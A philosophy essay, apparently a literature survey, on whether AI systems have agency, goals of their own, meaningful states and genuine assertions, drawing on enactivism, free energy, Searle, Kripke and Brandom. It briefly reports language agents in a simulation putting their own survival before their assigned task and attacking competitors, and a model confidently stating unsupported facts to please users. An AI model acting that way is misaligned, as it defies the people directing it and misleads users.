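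*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + *D*[ *q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*|*o*) ]

The first term is the surprise of an observation *o*. The second measures how far the organism's beliefs *q* about the world's hidden state *s* are from the beliefs given by Bayes' theorem after that observation. This second term is never negative, so improving the beliefs can lower *F* only to the level of the surprise. To reduce the surprise as well, the organism has to act, as Levine's cold creature does when it puts on a coat, and choosing such actions is called active inference.

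Kiverstein and colleagues admit that the free energy principle applies to far too many things. Its mathematics fits both Watt's governor and two pendulums that gradually come to swing in time with each other. One can describe each pendulum as inferring the state of the other, but neither can do anything to change their relationship. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In adaptive active inference, a system compares possible actions and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy. In 2020, Alexander Tschantz and colleagues showed that a simulated bacterium could learn to find food this way.

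Critics doubt that this is enough. Di Paolo and others argue that living things turn into something qualitatively new over their histories, as a caterpillar does, whereas a system that keeps returning to a steady state retains no trace of how it got there. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argue that the mathematics holds only for systems whose interactions with their environment are symmetrical, which would exclude the asymmetry that agency requires. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems hover near several stable patterns without settling into any of them, and so can be shaped by their past. They think active inference could model such systems, but know of no one who has done so yet.

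A recent application to AI raises the same question about whose goals an agent pursues. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, define agency by intentionality, rationality and explainability (*Active Inference*, 2026). In their models, an agent's desires are prior preferences, which play the same role as Levine's goal distribution. In a simple maze, they use a measure called empowerment to distinguish agents with no agency, some agency and a lot of agency. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information that an agent's actions could have with what it observes next. It is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if each of three actions reliably leads to a different observation, and zero if the agent will observe the same thing whatever it does.

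Empowerment measures how much difference an agent can make, and its preferences determine which differences it will try to make, but neither shows whether those preferences are its own. The formula is the same whether a preference comes from an organism's need for water or from a number that an engineer typed in. Wilson and colleagues even suggest that, as AI systems become more capable, people will control them best by adjusting their preferences from inside. So free energy can represent what is relevant to an agent once something else has settled what that is. Kiverstein and colleagues largely accept this, since they say the free energy principle needs the enactive approach to solve the problem of meaning.

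### Parts that wear out at different rates

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to make the enactive idea more exact by asking how a self-maintaining system changes over time. A cell can't rebuild all its parts at once, so each part has to last long enough for the others to be replaced. Some last for minutes and others for days. They also use the biologist Howard Pattee's idea of semantic closure, in which a system's symbols help build the mechanisms that read them. Genes, for example, specify the proteins that read genes.

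They separate four properties that other theories tend to run together:

- Autonomy is the ability to regenerate from within the structures that make the system work, using materials from outside.
- Goal-directedness is a tendency to maintain whatever keeps the system viable.
- Agency begins when the system changes how it deals with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, through expectations that arise from its own organisation.
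- Open-endedness is the ability to remake what it can sense and do, and even the norms by which it will stay viable.

López-Díaz and Gershenson object that theories explaining agency by stability and self-correction would also count flames, hurricanes and thermostats as agents, and they include *Defining Agency* among these theories. That is a little unfair, because a flame doesn't modulate its surroundings as the conditions in that 2009 paper require. Their own account adds anticipation. A bacterium that follows a rising concentration of sugar perhaps anticipates in a minimal way, but a cell that only repairs damage after it happens does not.

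These definitions do not restrict agency to living things, and López-Díaz and Gershenson intend their framework for artificial systems too. To have both autonomy and agency in their sense, a machine would have to replace its own failing parts, including those that do the replacing, before the failures stopped it. Its expectations would also have to arise from this activity, so that it foresaw a shortage of some material because its repairs depended on that material. An installed forecasting program would not be enough. The booking assistant has some foresight, because it can allow for a late connection, but it does not help maintain the computers it runs on. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not treat the four properties as stages that must come in order, so their account allows for machines with an unusual combination of them.

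### A program that guards its own power supply

Suppose a program runs on a rented computer and earns money to pay the electricity bill. The program and the electricity supply each keep the other going, so together they meet the bare definition of operational closure.

A program does much less than a bacterium to keep itself in existence. It does not make or repair the processor or disk it depends on. If the power fails, the program stops, but its file stays on the disk and will run as before when the power returns, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. Jonas contrasted living things with things that last by inertia, and the file is one of the latter.

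Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *OpenLife*. They gave six language agents memory, internet access and a means of payment, and let them run for about twelve weeks without assigned tasks. Every call to a language model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead. One agent initially spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep, because the software woke it every five minutes.

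None of the agents earned enough to support itself. One compiled its essays into a short book, which a stranger bought for five dollars on the 85th day. Starting in May, Masumori and colleagues paid the agents an allowance of 15 dollars a day to keep them running. The agents' messages became more spontaneous over the twelve weeks, but the researchers also changed the agents' instructions and software during the run and say they can't separate the effects. They don't claim closure or self-production for the agents. They also report that a language model that is good at solving problems people give it is much worse at finding and solving the problems that affect its own survival.

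The allowance shows that the agents were precarious in an odd way, since running out of money meant death only under a rule that the researchers had made and could relax when they liked. A patient whom a doctor keeps alive is still precarious, but the doctor has to work against the decay of the patient's body, while the researchers only had to stop enforcing their rule. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats precariousness, a body and participation in language as things that engineers can build in. It classes today's persistent personal assistants as lacking both a body and precariousness. A machine whose memory really wore away unless the machine obtained what it needed would be more like an organism than the six agents were, even if an engineer had designed the memory to wear away.

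Guarding the power supply also doesn't show that a program has any stake in the result. In an earlier simulation by Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, language agents that ran short of resources sometimes put their own survival before their assigned task and even attacked competitors. They had learned from texts by people, who have a stake in survival and often write about it. An agent could reproduce this behaviour without being a system that has to maintain itself.

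### Goals that someone else chose

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that organisms and AI systems differ in where their goals come from. Animals have goals such as survival and reproduction, whereas an AI system pursues the goal people designed it for. Any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals that serve that larger one. Her example is a program that monitors people's mental health and tends to overestimate the risk that they will harm themselves. The designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help explains why this is sensible, while the program's workings do not. She would also trace the goal of reproduction to people if scientists let artificial creatures reproduce because it was cheaper than making each generation from scratch.

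One reply is Dennett's point that natural selection gave humans their basic goals, much as the hibernating person in his story gave the robot its goals. Parents and teachers supply many others. If a goal that came from outside could not be a person's own, hardly anyone would have goals of their own.

Popa could answer that natural selection has no purposes, so people's goals do not serve anyone else's, while the program's goals do. This difference is real and matters for responsibility, her main concern. She grants AI systems a kind of agency, but not moral agency, and wants responsibility for their failures to go to designers and others who put them to use. The difference matters less for ownership. If parents have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, and the child grows up to love farming, the goal is the child's as well as theirs.

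Barandiaran and colleagues can accept all this, because their conditions concern how a system works now. They allow an agent to depend on others for its development and to adopt norms from its society, as long as it makes those norms its own and succeeding or failing by them has some effect on it. On their view, the assistant's goal is not its own because nothing in the assistant depends on reaching it, and this would still be so if the goal had arisen by accident.

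### Agency without a mind, and agency by degrees

Floridi rejects the demand for a self-maintaining organisation. In 2004 he and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent is anything that interacts with its environment, can operate without direct outside control, and adapts its behaviour based on past interactions. Whether a system qualifies depends on the level of detail at which one describes it. The definition doesn't require mental states, so in 2023 Floridi could describe systems like ChatGPT as having agency without intelligence. A thermostat interacts and runs by itself but doesn't learn, so it doesn't qualify. The booking assistant seems to qualify if it keeps notes on earlier bookings and uses them.

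Barandiaran and Almendros consider Floridi's account too liberal because an output is not yet an action, just as being blown towards a bicycle by the wind is not the same as reaching for it. But the assistant's purchase is hardly like being blown by the wind, since it would have bought something else if the flight had been full. Floridi's account captures that difference well enough and helps identify which systems can have effects that nobody specifically ordered. It leaves out goals, though, and was not meant to show whose goals a system pursues.

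Other writers rate a system on several dimensions of agency instead of asking whether it is an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises two such proposals. Leonard Dung uses goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, while Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The booking assistant would score well above a bacterium on planning and goal complexity. "Autonomy" here mostly has the weak sense of running without supervision, so a high score leaves open whether the assistant has any goals of its own. One could add self-maintenance as a dimension, on which the bacterium would score higher.

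Fourie's own three dimensions sort agency into categories rather than degrees: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight combinations. A company, for example, is a collective, non-human legal agent. Counting an AI system as an individual legal agent would be controversial, but Fourie argues that it would not have to be a moral agent first. Companies own property and sign contracts without a metabolism, so legal agency, at least, does not require the enactive conditions.

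### Choosing to die

Hunger strikes are a problem for the view that an agent's norms come from its need to stay in existence. A hunger striker refuses food that her body needs, and may know that she will die. Yet her refusal is deliberate and clearly serves her own goals, and it takes more self-control than eating.

The 2009 account can explain the striker's behavior because it allows norms to come from psychological and cultural life as well as from metabolism. She is maintaining an identity as someone who will not give in, which conflicts with her body's needs. Tomczyk makes a similar point about less extreme activities, such as writing a book or voting, which are hard to explain in terms of bodily survival.

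But death will end her identity too, so her action can't sustain it. One could say it lives on in the people who remember her, but someone may also choose to die in secret for a cause that nobody will connect with them. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a system that regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps sustain itself. She fits this definition because she has sustained herself for forty years, but her last action doesn't help sustain anything about her. The definition is therefore more plausible as a condition on agents than on each of their actions.

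On this reading, self-maintenance explains how a person comes to have norms, but not what those norms require. Years of living and acting make her capable of having commitments, and those commitments can require her to give up her life. This weakens the link between norms and survival, which was clear in the bacterium because what is good for it is simply what keeps it alive. An artificial agent would therefore not be disqualified just because its goals had nothing to do with its survival, but it would still need an organisation of its own that could make those goals belong to it.

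## Whether meaning requires consciousness or shared norms

Some philosophers would deny that a machine meant anything even if it carried useful information, made plans and sustained itself. One group thinks it would also have to be conscious, because only experience can make a thought definitely about one thing rather than another. Another thinks that to mean something is to take part in a practice in which people hold one another to what they say.

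### The connection principle

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle went beyond his Chinese room argument and claimed that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious, which he called the connection principle. A sleeping traveller still believes that her flight leaves on Tuesday, since she would consciously think so if someone woke her and asked. When she is awake, her depth perception relies partly on her brain comparing the images from her two eyes, but she can't become conscious of that process. On Searle's view, the process is not about distances, although psychologists find it useful to describe it as if it were.

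The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs Searle's argument as starting from "aspectual shape", his term for the way a thought presents its object. Thinking of Venus as Hesperus, for example, differs from thinking of it as Phosphorus. Searle held that no physical or functional fact about an unconscious state could determine which of the two thoughts it was, whereas the experience of a conscious thought does determine this. On this view, an unconscious state could have an aspectual shape only by being a disposition to produce conscious thoughts.

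Function may explain some differences in how a system represents a thing. An assistant that has stored only one of a flight's two numbers will find a seat under that number but miss the same seat under the other, which looks like a difference in how it represents the flight. Robert Van Gulick objected in 1995 that Searle's notion of an aspect already presupposes consciousness, and that his argument fails on a more neutral one.

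Fodor and Lepore argue in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle never stated the connection principle in a form that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. The principle might mean only that someone could consciously think a thought with the same content as a given unconscious state. Cognitive science can accept that, because linguists consciously think about the grammatical rules that children supposedly follow unconsciously. Or it might mean that the unconscious state itself could have been conscious, which may be false for reasons unrelated to meaning. For example, someone with a word on the tip of her tongue can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, so she seems to have an unconscious state that represents the word. Once she remembers the word, that state has very different effects and may no longer count as the same state. Similarly, a whisper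 can have the same content as a shout, even though that particular whisper perhaps could not have been a shout.

In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubted that many cognitive scientists care whether such processes count as mental. They did not have to care because, as Fodor and Lepore note, the unconscious states they study belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. Cognitive science could therefore leave open whether there could be "intentional zombies", which have states about things but could never be conscious. Fodor and Lepore found it plausible that such zombies are impossible, but thought that nobody had explained why. A language model may be the first serious candidate for an intentional zombie. Anyone who says that its states are about Lisbon and that it could never be conscious has to reject the connection principle.

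### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

A frog's state might mean "food" or "dark speck", but an experimenter can separate the two by showing the frog a dark bead, which is a speck but not food. Some pairs of contents can't be separated this way. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts" (ears, legs and so on that are still joined together), and the two are always present together.

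Counting does not settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because the linguist must also translate the speaker's words for "same" and for numbers. The linguist could point to an ear, then to a tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, this suggests that the word means "rabbit", but the answer is also true of parts if the speaker's word for "same" means "belonging to the same animal as". Although there is one rabbit and many parts, she can likewise translate the number words so that "one gavagai" means one connected group of parts. Every sentence the speaker accepts then comes out true on both translations.

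The same problem arises for thoughts. Any state that rabbits cause, undetached rabbit parts also cause, and natural selection could not have favoured detecting one over the other. Yet people seem to have thoughts that are definitely about rabbits rather than rabbit parts. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that they do, because thinking that rabbits have tails is a different experience from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". They use the term *phenomenal intentionality* for the intentionality that a state has purely because of what it is like to be in it.

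Horgan and Tienson argue that the experience of thinking different thoughts differs in more than the imagined sound of the words. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same whether it is about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, but people experience it differently depending on which meaning they hear. Some thoughts also occur without words, as when someone in a workshop reaches for a tool in a cabinet while discussing philosophy. To show how experience could determine what would make a thought true, Horgan and Tienson imagine a being whose experience is exactly like yours but which might be a brain in a vat. If you both seem to see a picture hanging crooked, both experiences are accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked.

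### Adding and quadding

Saul Kripke gave a mathematical version of the problem in 1982. Define an operation that agrees with addition up to some number *N*:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than *N*, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke's "quus" is an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are smaller than some number *N*, and gives 5 otherwise. If *N* is 57, we can test whether a person means "plus" by asking her for 68 + 57 and seeing whether she answers 125 or 5. But if *N* is larger than any number she could take in during her lifetime, every sum she has done or ever could do fits both operations.

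She might reply that she accepts the rule *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1 for every number. Quus breaks this rule. With *x* = 10 and *y* = *N* − 1, the left side is 5 and the right side is 10 + *N*. However, she has only used the rule for numbers below *N*, so a sceptic can say that by "every number" she means "every number below *N*".

Someone who thinks that function fixes content has a better reply. When a person adds, on paper or in her head, she works column by column and carries digits, and no step checks whether a number has reached *N*. So addition explains her answers without any need to mention *N*. The same reasoning favours the simpler reading of an electronic adder, which can also handle numbers only up to a certain size. A sceptic can still ask why the best explanation of the person's answers should settle what she means. But scientists settle most questions by choosing the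 best explanation, and it is not clear why meaning should have to meet a higher standard.

Conscious experience may not determine meaning any better. Kripke rejected the idea that meaning addition has a special feel, because no one could work out from a feeling how to answer a new sum. Thinking of plus also seems unlikely to feel different from thinking of quus when the two differ only for numbers too long to write down. The philosopher Robert Wilson reported in 2003 that he had twice thought that George Bush was president, first with images and sounds from a television speech and then without anything of the kind. If he was right, the same content need not come with the same experience. Bailey and Richards also doubt that experiences match contents closely enough to determine what would make a thought true. Some who think experience determines meaning allow different experiences to ground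 the same content, which fits Wilson's report but does not answer Kripke's objection.

The argument also implies dualism about consciousness, which many of its supporters would not want to accept. According to the argument, the physical facts, even all together, do not determine whether someone is thinking of rabbits, but her experience does. Two people could then be physically identical and have different experiences. Adam Pautz, who himself bases intentionality on consciousness, objects to the argument for this reason. A physicalist who believes that the brain fixes experience, and that experience fixes content, has to accept that physical facts fix content after all.

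Supporters of phenomenal intentionality can accept that an unconscious machine's states may have content. Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts, would ascribe that content to it. The content ultimately derives from the interpreter's conscious thoughts. By this test, the booking assistant could well have a state about Tuesday, though its content would be derived. Kriegel treats people's unconscious states the same way, so derived content of this kind still counts as content.

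Whether any present system is conscious is disputed. Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, explains that conscious experiences "feel some way for the subject". This is difficult to test in a system trained on people's descriptions of their feelings. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defends the possibility that only living things are conscious, though it allows that life need not be based on carbon. Anyone who accepted both the connection principle and the claim that only living things are conscious would have to conclude that nonliving things have no thoughts. They would agree with the enactive approach about machines, but for different reasons.

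### What a clerk takes on by saying that a flight is booked

Kripke found another answer to the quus puzzle in Wittgenstein. A person means addition because she belongs to a community that checks her sums and treats some answers as right and others, such as 5 for 68 + 57, as wrong. But a community, like a person, can do only finitely many sums, so the puzzle would return if meaning depended only on what its members are disposed to say. Robert Brandom therefore starts from norms about what people *ought* to say, given what they have already said.

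In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. To assert something is to take on a commitment, which others can ask the speaker to justify. For example, a travel agency clerk who tells a customer that her Tuesday flight is booked is committed to that claim, and the customer can ask the clerk to justify it. Each participant keeps score of what everyone is committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to.

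| What happens | What the clerk is committed to | Is she entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|
| She says that the Tuesday flight is booked | The customer has a seat on Tuesday and the payment did not fail | Yes, until someone has reason to doubt it |
| The customer asks how she knows, and she produces the airline's confirmation | The same | Yes, because she has given a reason |
| The customer notices that the confirmation is for Wednesday | The same | No |
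| The clerk says that she was mistaken and that the seat is on Wednesday | The customer has a seat on Wednesday | Yes |

In the third row, the clerk is still committed to something that she has no right to maintain, so she has to defend it or take it back. Her statement also gave the customer a licence to repeat it. If a colleague doubts that the customer will be in Lisbon on Tuesday, the customer can refer him to the clerk. (A duty to refund the ticket would come from the agency's contract. What the clerk took on by speaking was responsibility for its being true.)

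For Brandom, these connections give the sentence its meaning. A parrot could learn to squawk "booked" as reliably as the clerk whenever a confirmation arrived. But it would not treat "booked" as ruling out "the flight was full" or as a reason to stop looking for flights, so it would not have said that anything was booked. A theory based on tracked information alone has trouble explaining the difference between the parrot and the clerk.

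One objection is that people can keep score only if they already have thoughts about one another's commitments. Brandom replies that people can treat a move as wrong through what they do, such as refusing to rely on someone, before anyone can say or think that it is wrong. Animals and babies also pose a difficulty, because they don't exchange reasons, yet a dog looking for its ball seems to have the ball in mind. *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality* (Steiner, 2019) separates being directed at something from having content that could be true or false. On this view, the dog is directed at the ball but has no such content, which arises only in linguistic practices among creatures that are already directed at things. A language model that used language fluently without being directed at anything would be the opposite case, and Steiner's account gives no reason to think that language alone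 would give it content.

### Caring whether it is right

John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He later used chess to explain what he thought they lacked. If a player sees a rook move diagonally, she can't just note the new position and carry on. She looks again, asks whether someone knocked the piece, or accuses her opponent of cheating. If this kept happening and she couldn't explain it, she would have to stop regarding what she was playing as chess. Haugeland thought that this refusal to accept what the rules make impossible lets a player see a piece *as* a rook, and therefore also be wrong about it.

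Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by distinguishing reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers already do superbly. Judgment also requires a system to distinguish its representations from the world, and to hold itself answerable to the world when the two don't match. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, similarly describes a subject with a unified standpoint, from which it takes a position on how things are and revises that position for reasons.

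Suppose the booking assistant's file lists the ticket for Tuesday, but the airline's latest message gives Wednesday. The assistant could replace one word with the other and continue. Someone who cared which was true would see that the ticket can't be for both days, infer a mistake, and check before telling the traveller anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes the opposite behaviour in a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The paper attributes this to training on human feedback, which rewards a model for satisfying users even when it has no grounds for its answers.

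The example shows a fault that engineers can reduce by giving the model a calendar and rewarding it for admitting ignorance. Whether a model that reliably checked, admitted ignorance and refused to accept contradictions would then care about the truth depends on what caring is. If caring is a settled way of acting, nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing it, and some language agents already do part of it. If caring also requires feeling, Haugeland's requirement becomes a version of the view that meaning depends on consciousness. His chess player suggests the first reading, because the example depends on what she refuses to accept, however she feels about it.

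### Whether chatbots make assertions

Recent work frames these questions in terms of speech acts. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. First, people use chatbots largely because chatbots' output is often informative. Second, people distinguish between what a chatbot presents as fact and what it offers as fiction, since they complain of "hallucinations" only in the first case. Third, chatbots defend, explain and withdraw what they have said, as speakers do on Brandom's account.

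Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025) sets two requirements for asserting. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, which training for accuracy can supply, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. According to Williams and Bayne, the second requirement has three parts: others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may meet the first two parts, because training on human feedback adjusts them in response to people's verdicts. They illustrate why the third is needed with a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. People keep track of its credibility and it responds, but nobody would say that they had punished it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would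 probably have to be conscious, or care about itself or its surroundings, for anything to be bad for it.

This part of their argument brings the questions that Searle and Haugeland raised back into an account that began with social norms. The argument also has to fit companies. An airline can assert that a flight is on time and be harmed when people stop believing it, although the airline has no experiences of its own. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that the airline consists partly of people who do care what happens to it. That answer would not apply to a chatbot by itself, but it might apply to the chatbot and the company that runs it, taken together.

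A chatbot may speak on someone else's behalf, an idea similar to one Nickel proposed in 2013. For example, when a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, she does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne object that no particular person vouches for most of what a general chatbot says, since nobody chose or checked the words. They add that a proxy who only reads from a script is a mere channel, and chatbots do more than that, but a proxy who can choose what to say needs the same abilities as any other speaker.

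They propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers a question about her day with "zoo!" has some of the abilities that assertion requires and lacks others, and there may be no exact moment at which she becomes a full speaker. Chatbots have a different mixture, with a better command of the norms but less to lose. This description is sensible, but a traveller who has missed her conference needs to know who is answerable for what the assistant told her, and "partly the assistant" doesn't tell her enough. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't close this gap in responsibility. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility that can include them.

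Whether meaning requires consciousness or shared norms may not matter for passing on knowledge. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers an airport announcement that could come from an employee or a computer. A passenger can learn her gate from either. If the computer's announcement is only a "quasi-assertion", she has lost nothing unless the gate is wrong and she wants someone to account for the error.

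### When the assistant corrects itself

A traveller tells the booking assistant that it has bought a ticket for the wrong day. It agrees, apologises, and offers to change the ticket. The clerk did much the same, but an apology is also the most likely text to follow a complaint. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Brandom's account to language models and concludes that people include a model's outputs in their scorekeeping, while the model keeps no score itself. It is less clear that a language agent keeps no score if it has a file recording what it has told the traveller and what she has asked for. Such a file is something like a score, and we can test whether the assistant uses it as one.

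An experimenter could begin with a false complaint, in which the traveller insists that a Tuesday ticket is for Wednesday. An assistant that only continues the conversation in the likeliest way may apologise again, whereas one that takes responsibility for the accuracy of its claims will check the ticket and stand by what it said. The experimenter could also let the assistant discover a real mistake that nobody has complained about, and see whether it tells the traveller. After a correction, she could check whether it reviews everything that depended on the old claim, such as a hotel booked for Tuesday night or a message to a colleague. An assistant that says "Wednesday" but still sends the traveller's taxi on Tuesday has retracted the claim in words but is still acting on it.

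*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment, though it concerns other speakers. It tested 12 language models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that such a sentence may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. The models generally rated these sentences as more sensible than contradictions but less sensible than ordinary sentences, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make the models accept them more often.

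Zheng and colleagues then changed what the speaker was doing. In one version, a pupil, Robin, reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and reasonably adds that she doesn't believe it. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often in this version than when Robin asserted it. For ordinary sentences, the rise was 6 points. The models can therefore draw the distinction in question, between assertion and recitation, at least when somebody else is speaking.

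The last part of the experiment compared each model as a speaker with the same model as a listener. Asked what they would say if the evidence showed that the gate was closed but they believed it was open, the models said only that the gate was not closed. They followed their beliefs and would never have uttered Moore's sentence, yet as listeners they judged that someone who uttered it might be in that position. Their written reasoning often recalled the paradox by name (some models mentioned Moore in more than 89 per cent of cases) and applied a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

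That conclusion is a little too strong, because a listener can reasonably accept that other people speak by different norms from her own. People can also be bound by a rule they learned from a book, as drivers are by the highway code. But the results do show that a model's correct remarks about assertion are poor evidence of how it treats its own assertions. Testing that would require claims that the model has made itself and that turn out to matter later, as the booking assistant's do.

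Suppose the assistant passed all the tests, but the company deleted its file overnight, leaving it with no record of having said that the flight was booked. A clerk who forgot saying this would still be answerable for it, because the customer remembers it and the clerk's commitment never depended on her memory alone. On Brandom's account, then, whether the assistant has a commitment depends partly on whether other people still hold it to one. At present, people tend to hold the company responsible instead. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
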